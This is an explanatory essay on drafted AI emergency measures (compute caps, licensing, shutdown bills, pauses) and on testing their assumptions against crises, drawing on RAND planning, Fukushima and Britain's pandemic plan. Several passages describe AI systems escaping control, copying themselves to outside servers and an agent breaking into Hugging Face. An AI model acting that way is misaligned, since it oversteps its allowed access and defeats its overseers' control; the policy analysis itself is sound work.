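# What AI emergency policy proposals assume, and whether a crisis would leave those assumptions true

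## Which AI emergency measures have been drafted in advance, and why?

An AI emergency proposal is a law, treaty or government order written in advance, to be adopted or used after a crisis centred on artificial intelligence. The crisis could be a wave of cyberattacks, a frozen financial market, a pathogen designed with an AI model's help, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Campaign groups, academics and legislators have all drafted such proposals. Some would limit computing power, and others would require official permission before anyone builds or releases a powerful system. Others would let a government switch systems off, or would halt development temporarily. Each measure acts on a particular stage of making or using an AI model.

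### Training, running, and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of words, and developers then train the model further on tasks with graded answers. Once training ends, the numbers stay fixed, and anyone who has the file can run the model, using chips to compute an answer to each question. A large training run takes months in one or a few data centres, while the trained model runs all day in many places for millions of users.

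The public encounters AI only after it is deployed, so an angry legislature might ban companies from releasing new models but still let them train stronger ones in private. Some AI safety advocates think this would be harmful, because outsiders would know less about what the models can do, and weaker systems would get less real-world testing before much stronger ones arrived. Others reply that a company that cannot sell its models attracts less investment and so trains fewer of them. This disagreement is unresolved, and Congress is unlikely to resolve it well in an emergency session.

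Training and running AI systems both use compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, applies to systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as the standard unit when they count mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents", can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. A big training run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to do 10^26 operations. A developer with 32,000 H100s would need three months and a university with a hundred would need 80 years, which is why a compute threshold can pick out a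 handful of rich developers without naming them.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs only on the company's own servers, but switching off an open-weight model may require sending the order to thousands of people, many of them abroad.

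### Why write a law before anyone will pass it

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said in September 2026, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Stanciuc (2026) reports the remark alongside similar ones from Republicans in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Political scientists use the term "policy window", from John Kingdon's "multiple streams" account of how policy changes, for a short period in which a measure that was politically impossible can pass. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post on AI advocacy, gabsherm draws on Kingdon to argue that because windows are brief and hard to predict, the people who shape the resulting law are those who already have a draft text, a definition of the problem, and contacts who will read what they send.

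The post gives three examples from the US government. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support before the attacks of September 2001 became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. The bank rescue of 2008 drew on a plan that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A national commission published more than 80 cybersecurity recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack came to light in 2020, and Congress drew on them for the incident-reporting law it passed in 2022. All three laws grew out of relationships inside government, as gabsherm concedes, and an advocacy group with a good proposal does not have the Treasury's access.

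Officials also rely on what they personally know in a crisis. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, had spent his academic career studying the Great Depression. Anthony Fauci had three decades of experience with epidemics, and the contacts he had made through that work, when the pandemic began in 2020. But a response that is ready can still be the wrong one. After the 2001 attacks, the US government enacted intelligence reforms that old reports had proposed, but it also went to war with Iraq, an old enemy.

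These cases have led AI policy advocates to propose a "February 2020" checklist, named after the last weeks before covid-19 dominated politics. Each organisation picks the one to three AI crises it thinks most likely, writes down specific tasks for each, and revises the list twice a year. Its proponents expect to guess the crisis wrong, but think an imperfect plan is better than none. That is probably true of a list of phone calls, but less obviously true of a statute, which stays in force after everyone can see that the guess was wrong.

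The fullest case for early drafting comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the two leading AI powers have little reason to sign an agreement. The United States can regulate its companies at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. In their view, a crisis might change this where better summits would not, because it shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who normally block them. The opportunity is temporary, since attention shifts and interests become entrenched again. The Chatham House study of past crises adds that emergencies speed up existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. Covid-19, for example, was a large and urgent crisis but left few or no lasting international mechanisms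 behind.

Their example of a draft waiting in a drawer is the Kigali Amendment. Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are refrigerants that industry took up because they spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led text for phasing them down, in the form of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, was complete years before states adopted the amendment at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the early draft with a faster agreement, and they set out what an "off-the-shelf" AI treaty would need in order to work the same way:

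- States settle the core beforehand: the scope, the main obligations, the wording, and in general terms how to handle compliance.
- The rest comes in modules, so that governments can pick the sectors and institutions that match the crisis they actually have.
- Enforcement runs at least partly through bodies that already exist.

The Kigali Amendment is decent evidence that a finished text saves time, but much weaker evidence about emergencies. No disaster prompted its adoption in 2016. Diplomats wore down the objections in informal talks, and what the amendment depended on, above all a working treaty with regular meetings, was still in place when agreement became politically possible. A draft for use after an AI crisis has to work in whatever conditions the crisis leaves.

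Drafting a bill in advance does not guarantee a vote either. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its sponsors introduced it two days after the disclosure. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance for action before the November elections had essentially passed. This was a small crisis, though, and a larger one might keep action possible for longer.

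### Four kinds of draft

A **compute cap** is a legal limit on the compute that anyone may use in one training run or hold in one place. The main text is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI. The treaty has no force unless states sign it. American bills use compute figures for a milder purpose. In the U.S. Senate bill, the 10^26 figure determines which developers have duties, and a developer that accepts those duties may train as large a model as it can afford.

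**Licensing regimes.** A licensing regime forbids people to build or release certain AI systems without official approval. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which the senators introduced on September 29, 2025, would create part of such a regime. Developers above the threshold would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day, and the bill counts an open-source release as deployment. But the bill doesn't require systems to pass the tests, so a developer who cooperates fully may release a model that did badly. Licensing itself appears only among the permanent rules that the department must recommend to Congress within 360 days. The department must also work out options, up to nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. A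 model law that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published in 2024 would create a full permit system. A model law is written like a statute but has no sponsor, and any legislator is free to introduce it.

**Shutdown orders.** A shutdown order is a government command to a company to restrict or switch off a particular AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue such orders. It was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The AI Emergency Button Act, by the Republican senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would instead put the switch under company control, according to Everett and Gold. It would ensure that a switch exists but let the company decide whether to use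 it, even though using it would lose the company money. In September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can stop. The Senate blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

**Pauses.** A pause is a temporary halt to specified AI development by one or more developers or states. Most texts on pauses are statements of intent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the labs carried on. More recent appeals, such as "Pacing the Frontier", have no legal force either, but the industry has become more receptive. Stanciuc reports that on a Saturday in September 2026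 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further with a bill that would ban superintelligence outright, which makes it a prohibition rather than a pause because it involves no restart.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies, including Chinese firms, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below thresholds they had set beforehand. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that eight of the twenty never published the safety framework they had promised. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development in February 2026, citing collective action problems, meaning that stopping alone achieves little if competitors keep going.

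### A Chinese version

The same paper proposes adding such thresholds to China's existing emergency management system. China's emergency law divides disaster management into four phases. The first covers prevention and preparation, the second monitoring and early warning, the third the response itself, and the fourth rebuilding afterwards. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and grade incidents at four levels of severity. However, existing Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures.

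Zhang and colleagues propose using "frontier safety policies" to cover catastrophes. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance (such as useful help with a biological weapon), commits to testing for them, and lists the safeguards it will add when a model reaches each threshold. The thresholds and planned safeguards would serve the prevention phase, and the regular tests would serve as early warning. China already requires providers of public-facing models that can sway public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues would make registration conditional on having a safety policy and passing tests for dangerous capabilities. This would in effect be a licensing regime, and it would be quick to set up because the registry already exists. For the response phase, they suggest that developers cut off access to a dangerous model and that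 data-centre operators deny hardware to a model that is copying itself.

It is an academic proposal. Regulators could adopt it by extending a recommended technical standard, or legislators could include it in the national AI law that the State Council has repeatedly said is being prepared. By the proposal's own account, safety policies work best against foreseen, measurable dangers, and much depends on how honestly companies test themselves.

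### Ordinary rules that a crisis might speed up

Zhang and colleagues compare their plan to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. An emergency proposal in the strict sense is like a fire escape, because it does little until a particular event or finding triggers it. Building codes apply all the time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) resemble building codes. Under all three, large developers write down how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents quickly. California allows 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent, New York 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU code two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Emergency proposals depend on these rules more than they tend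 to state, because officials can hardly respond to an incident that nobody has reported.

Congress has its own draft AI legislation, which a crisis could lead it to pass simply because the drafts already exist. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June, before the Hugging Face breach, and later turned it into a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a text that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, a power that comes close to licensing.

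Bills of this sort also include measures beyond their main purpose, such as limits on state AI rules. The Senate text would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, although Broadband Breakfast describes a November outline from Trahan that would keep the stricter state laws. Congress, acting in a hurry, could pass the older version and remove working state rules during an emergency.

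### Written in calm, used in damage

All these texts were written in a functioning economy, with chips arriving on schedule and officials at work, and they take much of this for granted. A hidden assumption is a condition that a proposal needs in order to work but neither states nor provides for. The U.S. Senate bill, for instance, gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its testing programme, which is tight but possible in normal times. If Congress passed the bill because of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, the same department would be busy restoring power.

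A crisis can also make a drafted measure easier to carry out. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a shock to concentrate authority and weaken vetoes. A rival government that had refused inspections may also want them after a bad enough scare. Whether a measure would work in a crisis therefore depends on which of the conditions it needs would be gone by the time anyone used it, and which the crisis would have created.

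## How can one find an assumption that a crisis would break?

The US Army faced a version of this problem at the end of the Cold War, when it wanted a doctrine for wars up to thirty years away. Its planners had been extending current trends into a single most likely future, but after the Soviet empire collapsed, those trends were no longer much use. RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does a lot of work for the American armed forces, had been developing an alternative, which *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes in five steps. Planners take an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work, instead of trying to predict the future.

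This suits emergency proposals, which already exist as drafts. But the method needs one change, because RAND built it for plans that an organisation carries out all the time, whereas an emergency proposal is used only after something has gone badly wrong.

### From a plan to its assumptions

Take an invented order as the plan: after an AI emergency, a government stops every training run above 10^26 operations for ninety days.

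The first step is to list what the plan assumes. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, whether or not it is true. The dangerous ones are often judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts. Few plans state all their assumptions, so planners have to infer the rest from the choices behind the plan. For example, an army's decision to favour attack over defence implies a belief about the enemy, whereas a promise to train excellent soldiers reveals nothing, since no army sets out to train bad ones. In the invented order, the choice of ninety days implies that something useful can happen in that time. Omissions can also reveal assumptions. If the order has no instructions for a case where officials can't reach the data centres, its drafter presumably assumed that they could.

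RAND's team went through the Army's 1990 draft doctrine in this way and agreed with its writers on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of them and left eight implicit.

Most assumptions don't matter much. To find those that do, planners suppose that each one is false and see how much of the plan would have to change. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but its doctrine would have been the same without them. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, and if they hadn't, the doctrine would have been in serious trouble. The 1993 report calls assumptions like the second "important". Dewar's 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the clearer term "load-bearing".

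In the second step, planners mark the load-bearing assumptions that are vulnerable, which are those that some plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. Experts are bad at this because they drift into saying what they expect to happen. RAND therefore asked sixteen experts to imagine they had just woken from a thirty-year sleep and had to say what the Army should look like. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and the questions showed what they thought might have changed. The exercise would work just as well for an official who has to sign the ninety-day order the morning after a crisis. One of her first questions would probably be "Is our network running?"

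### Signposts, shaping and hedging

The other three steps deal with the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption getting weaker. A shaping action is something the organisation does now to keep the assumption true (or, occasionally, to make it fail). A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, taking an unreliable car to the garage is shaping, and asking the neighbour whether you could borrow hers is hedging.

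The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used a similar method before RAND named it. Shell was considering a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European states had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union. If relations with Moscow improved, cheap Soviet gas would enter the market and prices would fall. Shell's planners wrote a scenario for that, and as signposts they chose Soviet politicians and economists who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, the company worked to cut the platform's cost and declined to buy other oil firms at the high prices of the time. When the oil price fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

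One load-bearing assumption of the invented order is that officials know where the big training runs are. A signpost would be developers starting to rent computing power abroad. The government could shape the outcome by paying for a proper register of data centres, and hedge by keeping paper copies of it in two cities.

Dewar and colleagues also offer a rule for when to act. The organisation can wait if warning that the assumption is failing will come early enough to carry out the action afterwards. It can also wait if there will be no warning but the action is quick enough to be useful after the assumption has failed. Otherwise it should act now. Crises give little warning and leave little time, so most hedges for an emergency proposal should be carried out now.

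Hedging against an assumption's failure can also undermine shaping, the effort to keep the assumption true. If a government stockpiles chips in case an AI treaty fails, the other side may conclude that the treaty is about to fail and begin stockpiling too.

The method's value is hard to measure because, as Dewar admits, nobody can count the surprises it has prevented. His best anecdote is about a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the boom would continue. When the analysts pointed this out, the head of planning was taken aback and agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before he had got far.

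*Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) warns that the method is no use for planning from scratch, and the RAND team had earlier got poor results from applying it to an Army shopping list that ignored cost. The list contained no hard choices, so it could cover almost any future and revealed hardly any assumptions. An open letter that asks for a pause has much the same problem. A bill with deadlines, penalties and a named agency looks more fragile under this method, but partly because it contains more commitments.

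### The chance that counts is the chance given the crisis

Under RAND's test, an assumption is vulnerable if it could fail at some point within the planning period. This test suits an army because an army has to be ready every day. For an emergency proposal, the relevant probability is that an assumption holds given that the crisis has happened, written P(A | C), where A is the assumption and C is the crisis.

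The overall chance that an assumption holds, P(A), can be a very poor guide to whether it would hold in a crisis. Suppose the crisis has a 5% chance of happening in the next few years, and the assumption has a 50% chance of holding if it happens and a 92% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.90. An expert who puts the assumption at 90% is right, but it still has a 50% chance of being false in the crisis, when somebody needs it.

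The gap gets wider when a plan has several assumptions. Here is an illustrative case, with made-up numbers. The ninety-day order needs five things to be true:

- officials know where the large training runs are;
- the enforcing agency is able to work;
- the companies obey;
- the courts leave the order in force;
- no rival state uses the ninety days to race ahead.

If each assumption has a 0.9 chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or 0.59. Suppose the crisis is a cyberattack that the government blames on a rival state. The agency's own systems were among the targets, and the rival has little reason to hold back. If the chances of those two assumptions fall to 0.5 each and the other three stay at 0.9, the chance that all five hold drops to 0.9^3 × 0.5^2, or 0.18.

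The assumptions are probably not independent, since a company is more likely to obey an agency that is visibly working, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that. A plan can't be more likely to work than its weakest assumption is to hold, and its chance of failing can't be more than the sum of the assumptions' separate chances of failing. These limits put the order's chance of working between 0.5 and 0.9 on an ordinary day and between 0 and 0.5 after the attack, so its highest possible chance after the attack equals its lowest possible chance before it.

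Nobody has real numbers like these for a blockade of Taiwan. Usually one can say only whether a crisis would make an assumption more likely to hold, less likely to hold, or neither. That is often enough to find a proposal's weak point.

Conditioning on the crisis also makes it practical to plan for assumptions that fail together. M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, so ten can fail in 1,023, which is too many for any staff to plan for. Dewar and colleagues at RAND therefore treat failed assumptions one at a time, except where a particular combination clearly has special effects. Emergency proposals usually fall under that exception, because a crisis tends to break several assumptions at once. But a given crisis breaks particular assumptions, so the planner needs to examine only the combinations that a few plausible crises would produce.

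### When the trigger also disables the plan

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components installed as backups for each other. The risk handbook of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes several ways to calculate the probability of such a failure. The simplest is the beta factor model, which splits a component's chance of failure, Q, in two. A share β comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest, 1 − β, comes from faults in that component alone.

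Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures were independent, both would fail one time in ten thousand, or 0.0001. But suppose a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1). The chance that both fail is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 from the shared cause, plus 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008, from separate faults. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent failures. A third generator of the same type barely helps, because the shared cause would still disable all three with a chance of 0.001.

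The worst common cause of failure for an emergency proposal is the event that triggers it. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Suppose the agency that enforces the ninety-day order is out of action one day in a hundred, three in ten of the crises that would trigger the order are cyberattacks, and such an attack disables the agency half the time. The chance that the agency is out of action when the order is triggered is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.16. This is about sixteen times the everyday rate, and no drill would reveal it, because drills held on ordinary days would go fine 99 times out of 100.

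Nuclear analysts look for common causes of failure by grouping components that share a purpose, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a location. A drafter can group assumptions in much the same way. For example, the assumptions that inspectors can travel to a data centre and that its owner will answer an official's email both depend on electricity. When nuclear analysts assess a real incident, they also enter the broken component in the model as failed, so that the model properly accounts for the chance that a shared cause has affected related components. A drafter can likewise suppose that a crisis has happened and recheck each assumption.

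### Five test crises

Which crises should one enter? Five very different ones cover most of what the drafts are for.

1. A contained loss-of-control incident. An AI system does something serious that its developer did not intend, such as copying itself to outside servers or breaking into another company, and people stop it within days. Nobody dies and the damage is small. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was a mild real case.
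2. A destructive attack carried out with AI. Human attackers use AI models to shut down power, water or payments for weeks, or to make and release a pathogen. Many people are harmed, and for some time it may be unclear who did it or how much the AI contributed.
3. A blockade or war over Taiwan. China cuts the island off or invades it, and with it goes most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. AI need not have caused any of this.
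4. A crash in AI investment. Share prices collapse, lenders withdraw, building sites for data centres go quiet and some developers go bankrupt. The sums are large: forecasts that Chatham House cites put the capital spending of the biggest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026.
5. The sudden appearance of a dangerous model out of reach. Either a rival state turns out to have it, or somebody publishes its weights, and either way no order to a domestic company will switch it off.

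Real crises may combine these. A war over Taiwan, for example, would very likely cause a crash. They are still worth considering separately because they damage different things. A crash leaves officials at work and chips in place, whereas a pathogen could empty the offices while the data centres keep running.

Two of the five involve no AI failure. They belong in a test of AI proposals because governments in a crisis turn to drafts they already have. A war over Taiwan, which makes the chips, would lead them to consider limits on computing power even if no AI model had failed.

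### Is any crisis the right size?

There is an argument that emergency proposals can't work however well people draft them. It runs as follows:

1. Governments will adopt these proposals only when a crisis opens a policy window.
2. A small crisis leaves chips, markets, agencies and alliances intact, but it doesn't open a window.
3. A crisis large enough to open a window damages chips, markets, agencies or alliances.
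4. The proposals need those things undamaged.

So a proposal is either workable and stuck in a drawer, or adopted and useless.

The second premise has considerable support. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that what one person sees as a warning shot may look to another like a minor, easily patched bug, and people who want to dismiss a small incident can always do so. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favours an immediate halt to frontier development, lists eight conditions for an event to produce effective action, including that it is sudden and surprising, that people blame AI for it, and that they respond by wanting less AI. Small incidents mostly fail the surprise condition. Police have dropped tear gas from drones, and robots have captured positions in Ukraine, but each step came gradually enough that the public got used to it.

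But the size of the window does not track the size of the damage. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, hit only the billing systems, but the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to a presidential commission and major reforms of the nuclear regulator. *When have warning shots led to international ...*, an essay on the blog The Option Space, attributes this response to fear, contradictory official statements and a film about a very similar accident released twelve days earlier.

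WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, is a comparable case. It infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. According to Chatham House, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but very little changed internationally because no international body had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. Three Mile Island produced no treaty either. This suggests that the second premise is roughly right about treaties but wrong about domestic laws. A country can reform itself after a scare, but a treaty seems to need harm that crosses borders.

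Covid-19 supports the third premise, since governments were occupied with managing the pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expects a pathogen made with AI to be worse, because it might overwhelm governments while barely slowing AI developers, and the time for acting on AI would run out while everyone was busy. People might also draw the opposite lesson and call for more AI in medicine. And if a hostile state carried out an AI attack during a wider conflict, the public would direct its anger at that state rather than at the technology.

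The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the counterexample. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values and led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States, new international capital rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board. Chatham House attributes these reforms partly to the harm hitting all the major economies at once and in the same way, and partly to institutions that already existed. Central banks and finance ministries ran the response; they had many problems but, unlike the banks, had not failed. Chernobyl in 1986 was similar. Fallout spread across Europe, and within five months states had negotiated two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the explosion had not damaged.

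A crisis defeats a plan by damaging what the plan needs, so its size is the wrong thing to measure. The 2008 crash was enormous but left intact most of what the response relied on. Whether the third and fourth premises hold therefore depends on the particular crisis and the particular draft. A crash in AI investment could defeat a scheme that relies on fees from developers, as a cyberattack could defeat one that relies on computer networks, but each scheme might come through the other's crisis quite well.

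A crisis can also make an assumption more likely to hold. Cold War tension had blocked binding rules on nuclear accidents for years. The Soviet Union tried to conceal Chernobyl and admitted it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation, but in the same year it joined in negotiating rules on early notification. If a proposal is hopeless in calm times mainly because of one assumption, a crisis that makes that assumption more likely can help the proposal even while weakening others. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a pause needs four assumptions that each have a 0.9 chance of holding in ordinary times and a fifth, a rival's consent, that has a 0.1 chance. The chance that all five hold is about 0.07. If a crisis cuts two of the four to 0.5 but frightens the rival enough to raise the chance of its consent to 0.6, the overall chance rises to 0.12, which is still low but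 nearly twice what it was.

The first premise may be wrong as well, because political will can build without a catastrophe. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the blog The Real AI, argues that concern about AI has grown for over fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026, and that events like the Hugging Face incident add to it. On this view, politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but AI may put their lives at risk. Governments also understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. A commenter doubts this, arguing that most people form such beliefs emotionally and need something vivid to change them.

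Whether small events add up or wear off seems to depend on whether somebody builds something after each one. The relatively small accident at Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but the American nuclear industry responded by setting up a body to inspect its own plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, seven years later, operators around the world used that body as the model for an international association. The drone incidents led to nothing comparable. There is a little evidence of this pattern in AI policy. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* reports that some people who had made crisis plans of the kind it recommends found them very helpful during the Hugging Face breach.

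If political will builds up this way, governments may adopt a measure in one crisis and first use it in another. Congress might pass a shutdown power after a contained incident, when every agency is working and every chip factory is open, and the first shutdown order might come three years later, during a destructive attack. The drafter then has to test the measure against both the crisis that would get it passed and the crisis in which it would be used.

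## What happened when earlier emergency plans met their emergencies?

No AI emergency plan has been through a large crisis, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Governments had plans for a nuclear accident in Japan, a pandemic in Britain, the failure of a Swiss bank and several oil shocks. Each time, something close to what they had planned for happened, and officials did something that wasn't in the plan.

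### The emergency centre near Fukushima

Under Japanese law, the government had to coordinate its response to a nuclear accident from a permanent local headquarters, the "off-site centre". The one for the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant stood about 5 km from the reactors. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck, followed by a tsunami more than 15 metres high. The reactors lost their cooling, and more than 110,000 people left their homes. The off-site centre failed. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), from the official Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, attributes this to planners not expecting a nuclear accident and an earthquake at the same time, and to the building's inability to keep radiation out, even though it was built for nuclear emergencies.

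The earthquake cut the centre's power and broke the pump that supplied the emergency generators from their main fuel tank, so the generators ran only until a small reserve tank was empty. By noon the next day, only the satellite connection worked. Of the centre's six satellite phones, one had a poor signal and two were in vehicles parked outdoors, where rising radiation made them unusable. The senior vice-minister who was to take charge left Tokyo by car at about 17:00, got stuck in traffic, and arrived by military helicopter around midnight. Six nearby towns were supposed to send staff, but according to the Investigation Committee, only one did, because the other five were coping with the damage and evacuating their residents.

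The building had no air filters. Another ministry had pointed this out in February 2009, but the nuclear regulator took no concrete steps. The committee's later chapter, *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, puts the radiation on the morning of March 15 at about 1,870 microsieverts an hour outdoors and 15 indoors, though the interim report had given 100 to 200 indoors. At 15 microsieverts an hour, staff would have taken almost three weeks to receive the dose of a typical chest CT scan, so the missing filters may have mattered less than the shortage of food, water and fuel. That shortage began around March 13 because the evacuation zone had cut off deliveries. Local officials were already using the planned backup site for the earthquake response, and radiation was rising there too, so on March 15 the staff moved to the prefectural government's offices.

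The centre also lacked legal authority. Its head could give instructions to local governments only if the prime minister delegated that power to him, a step the government rehearsed in its national drill every year. On March 11, officials from the regulator took a draft of the announcement to the prime minister's office but did not ask him to approve it. When he asked about the emergency law, they couldn't answer because they hadn't brought the text. The local headquarters asked about its authority repeatedly, never got a definite answer, and went ahead as if it had been given the power.

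In practice, the prime minister's office in Tokyo made the main decisions. On March 15, Prime Minister Naoto Kan set up a joint headquarters inside the head office of TEPCO, the plant's owner. No manual provided for it, but several participants said communication improved afterwards.

Some of the preparation worked. At Fukushima Dai-ichi, about 400 TEPCO employees gathered in an earthquake-resistant building on site within 15 minutes. They knew the evacuation routes from a drill a week earlier, and the company's own video link let them confer with head office. At the sister plant, Fukushima Dai-ni, operators checked that each backup method of injecting water worked before they switched to it. At one Dai-ichi reactor, however, operators turned off the running system first and then went more than six hours without a replacement. The comparison is not entirely fair because, as the committee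 notes in *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, Dai-ni still had outside power.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's planners foresaw a pandemic. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance in any year and 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. Their note, reproduced in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), included the sentence "We have contingency plans." At 3% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic between 2011 and 2020 was about 24%.

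The main plan, a 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza, assumed that a new virus would spread through the population and that the task was to manage the sick and the dead. The planners did not consider suppressing the virus. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that nobody had thought lockdowns possible until China imposed one in 2020. The assumption that failed was therefore partly political, because the crisis made available a measure that the planners had never seen as an option.

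Ministers then dropped the strategy, which Hancock called "woefully inadequate". The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse testified that the government devised lockdown on the spot, with no guidelines for when to use it. The health department had been responsible for preparing for a pandemic, but the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office ran the response. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic, and the government's pandemic spending will exceed £376 billion.

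Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, defended this gap. She said that detailed plans for every contingency would have been impossible with the staff available. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that a prescriptive plan would have been of limited use, but it wanted a set of options, with their likely costs and side effects, for diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to 10% or more of those infected.

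The inquiry criticises the 2011 strategy harshly, but it also points out that nobody ever properly tested it. Nobody had revised it either, though officials recorded in November 2018 and again in November 2019 that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant only a minor update. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, suggested printing an expiry date on such documents.

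### A bank with full marks

After the crash of 2008, regulators required the largest banks to prepare for their own failure. In a "resolution", the authorities take control of a failing bank, impose its losses on shareholders and certain bondholders, and keep deposits available and payments running. The aim is to avoid a public bailout. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that a regulator's study covering the months before Credit Suisse's collapse gave the bank full marks for its resolution planning.

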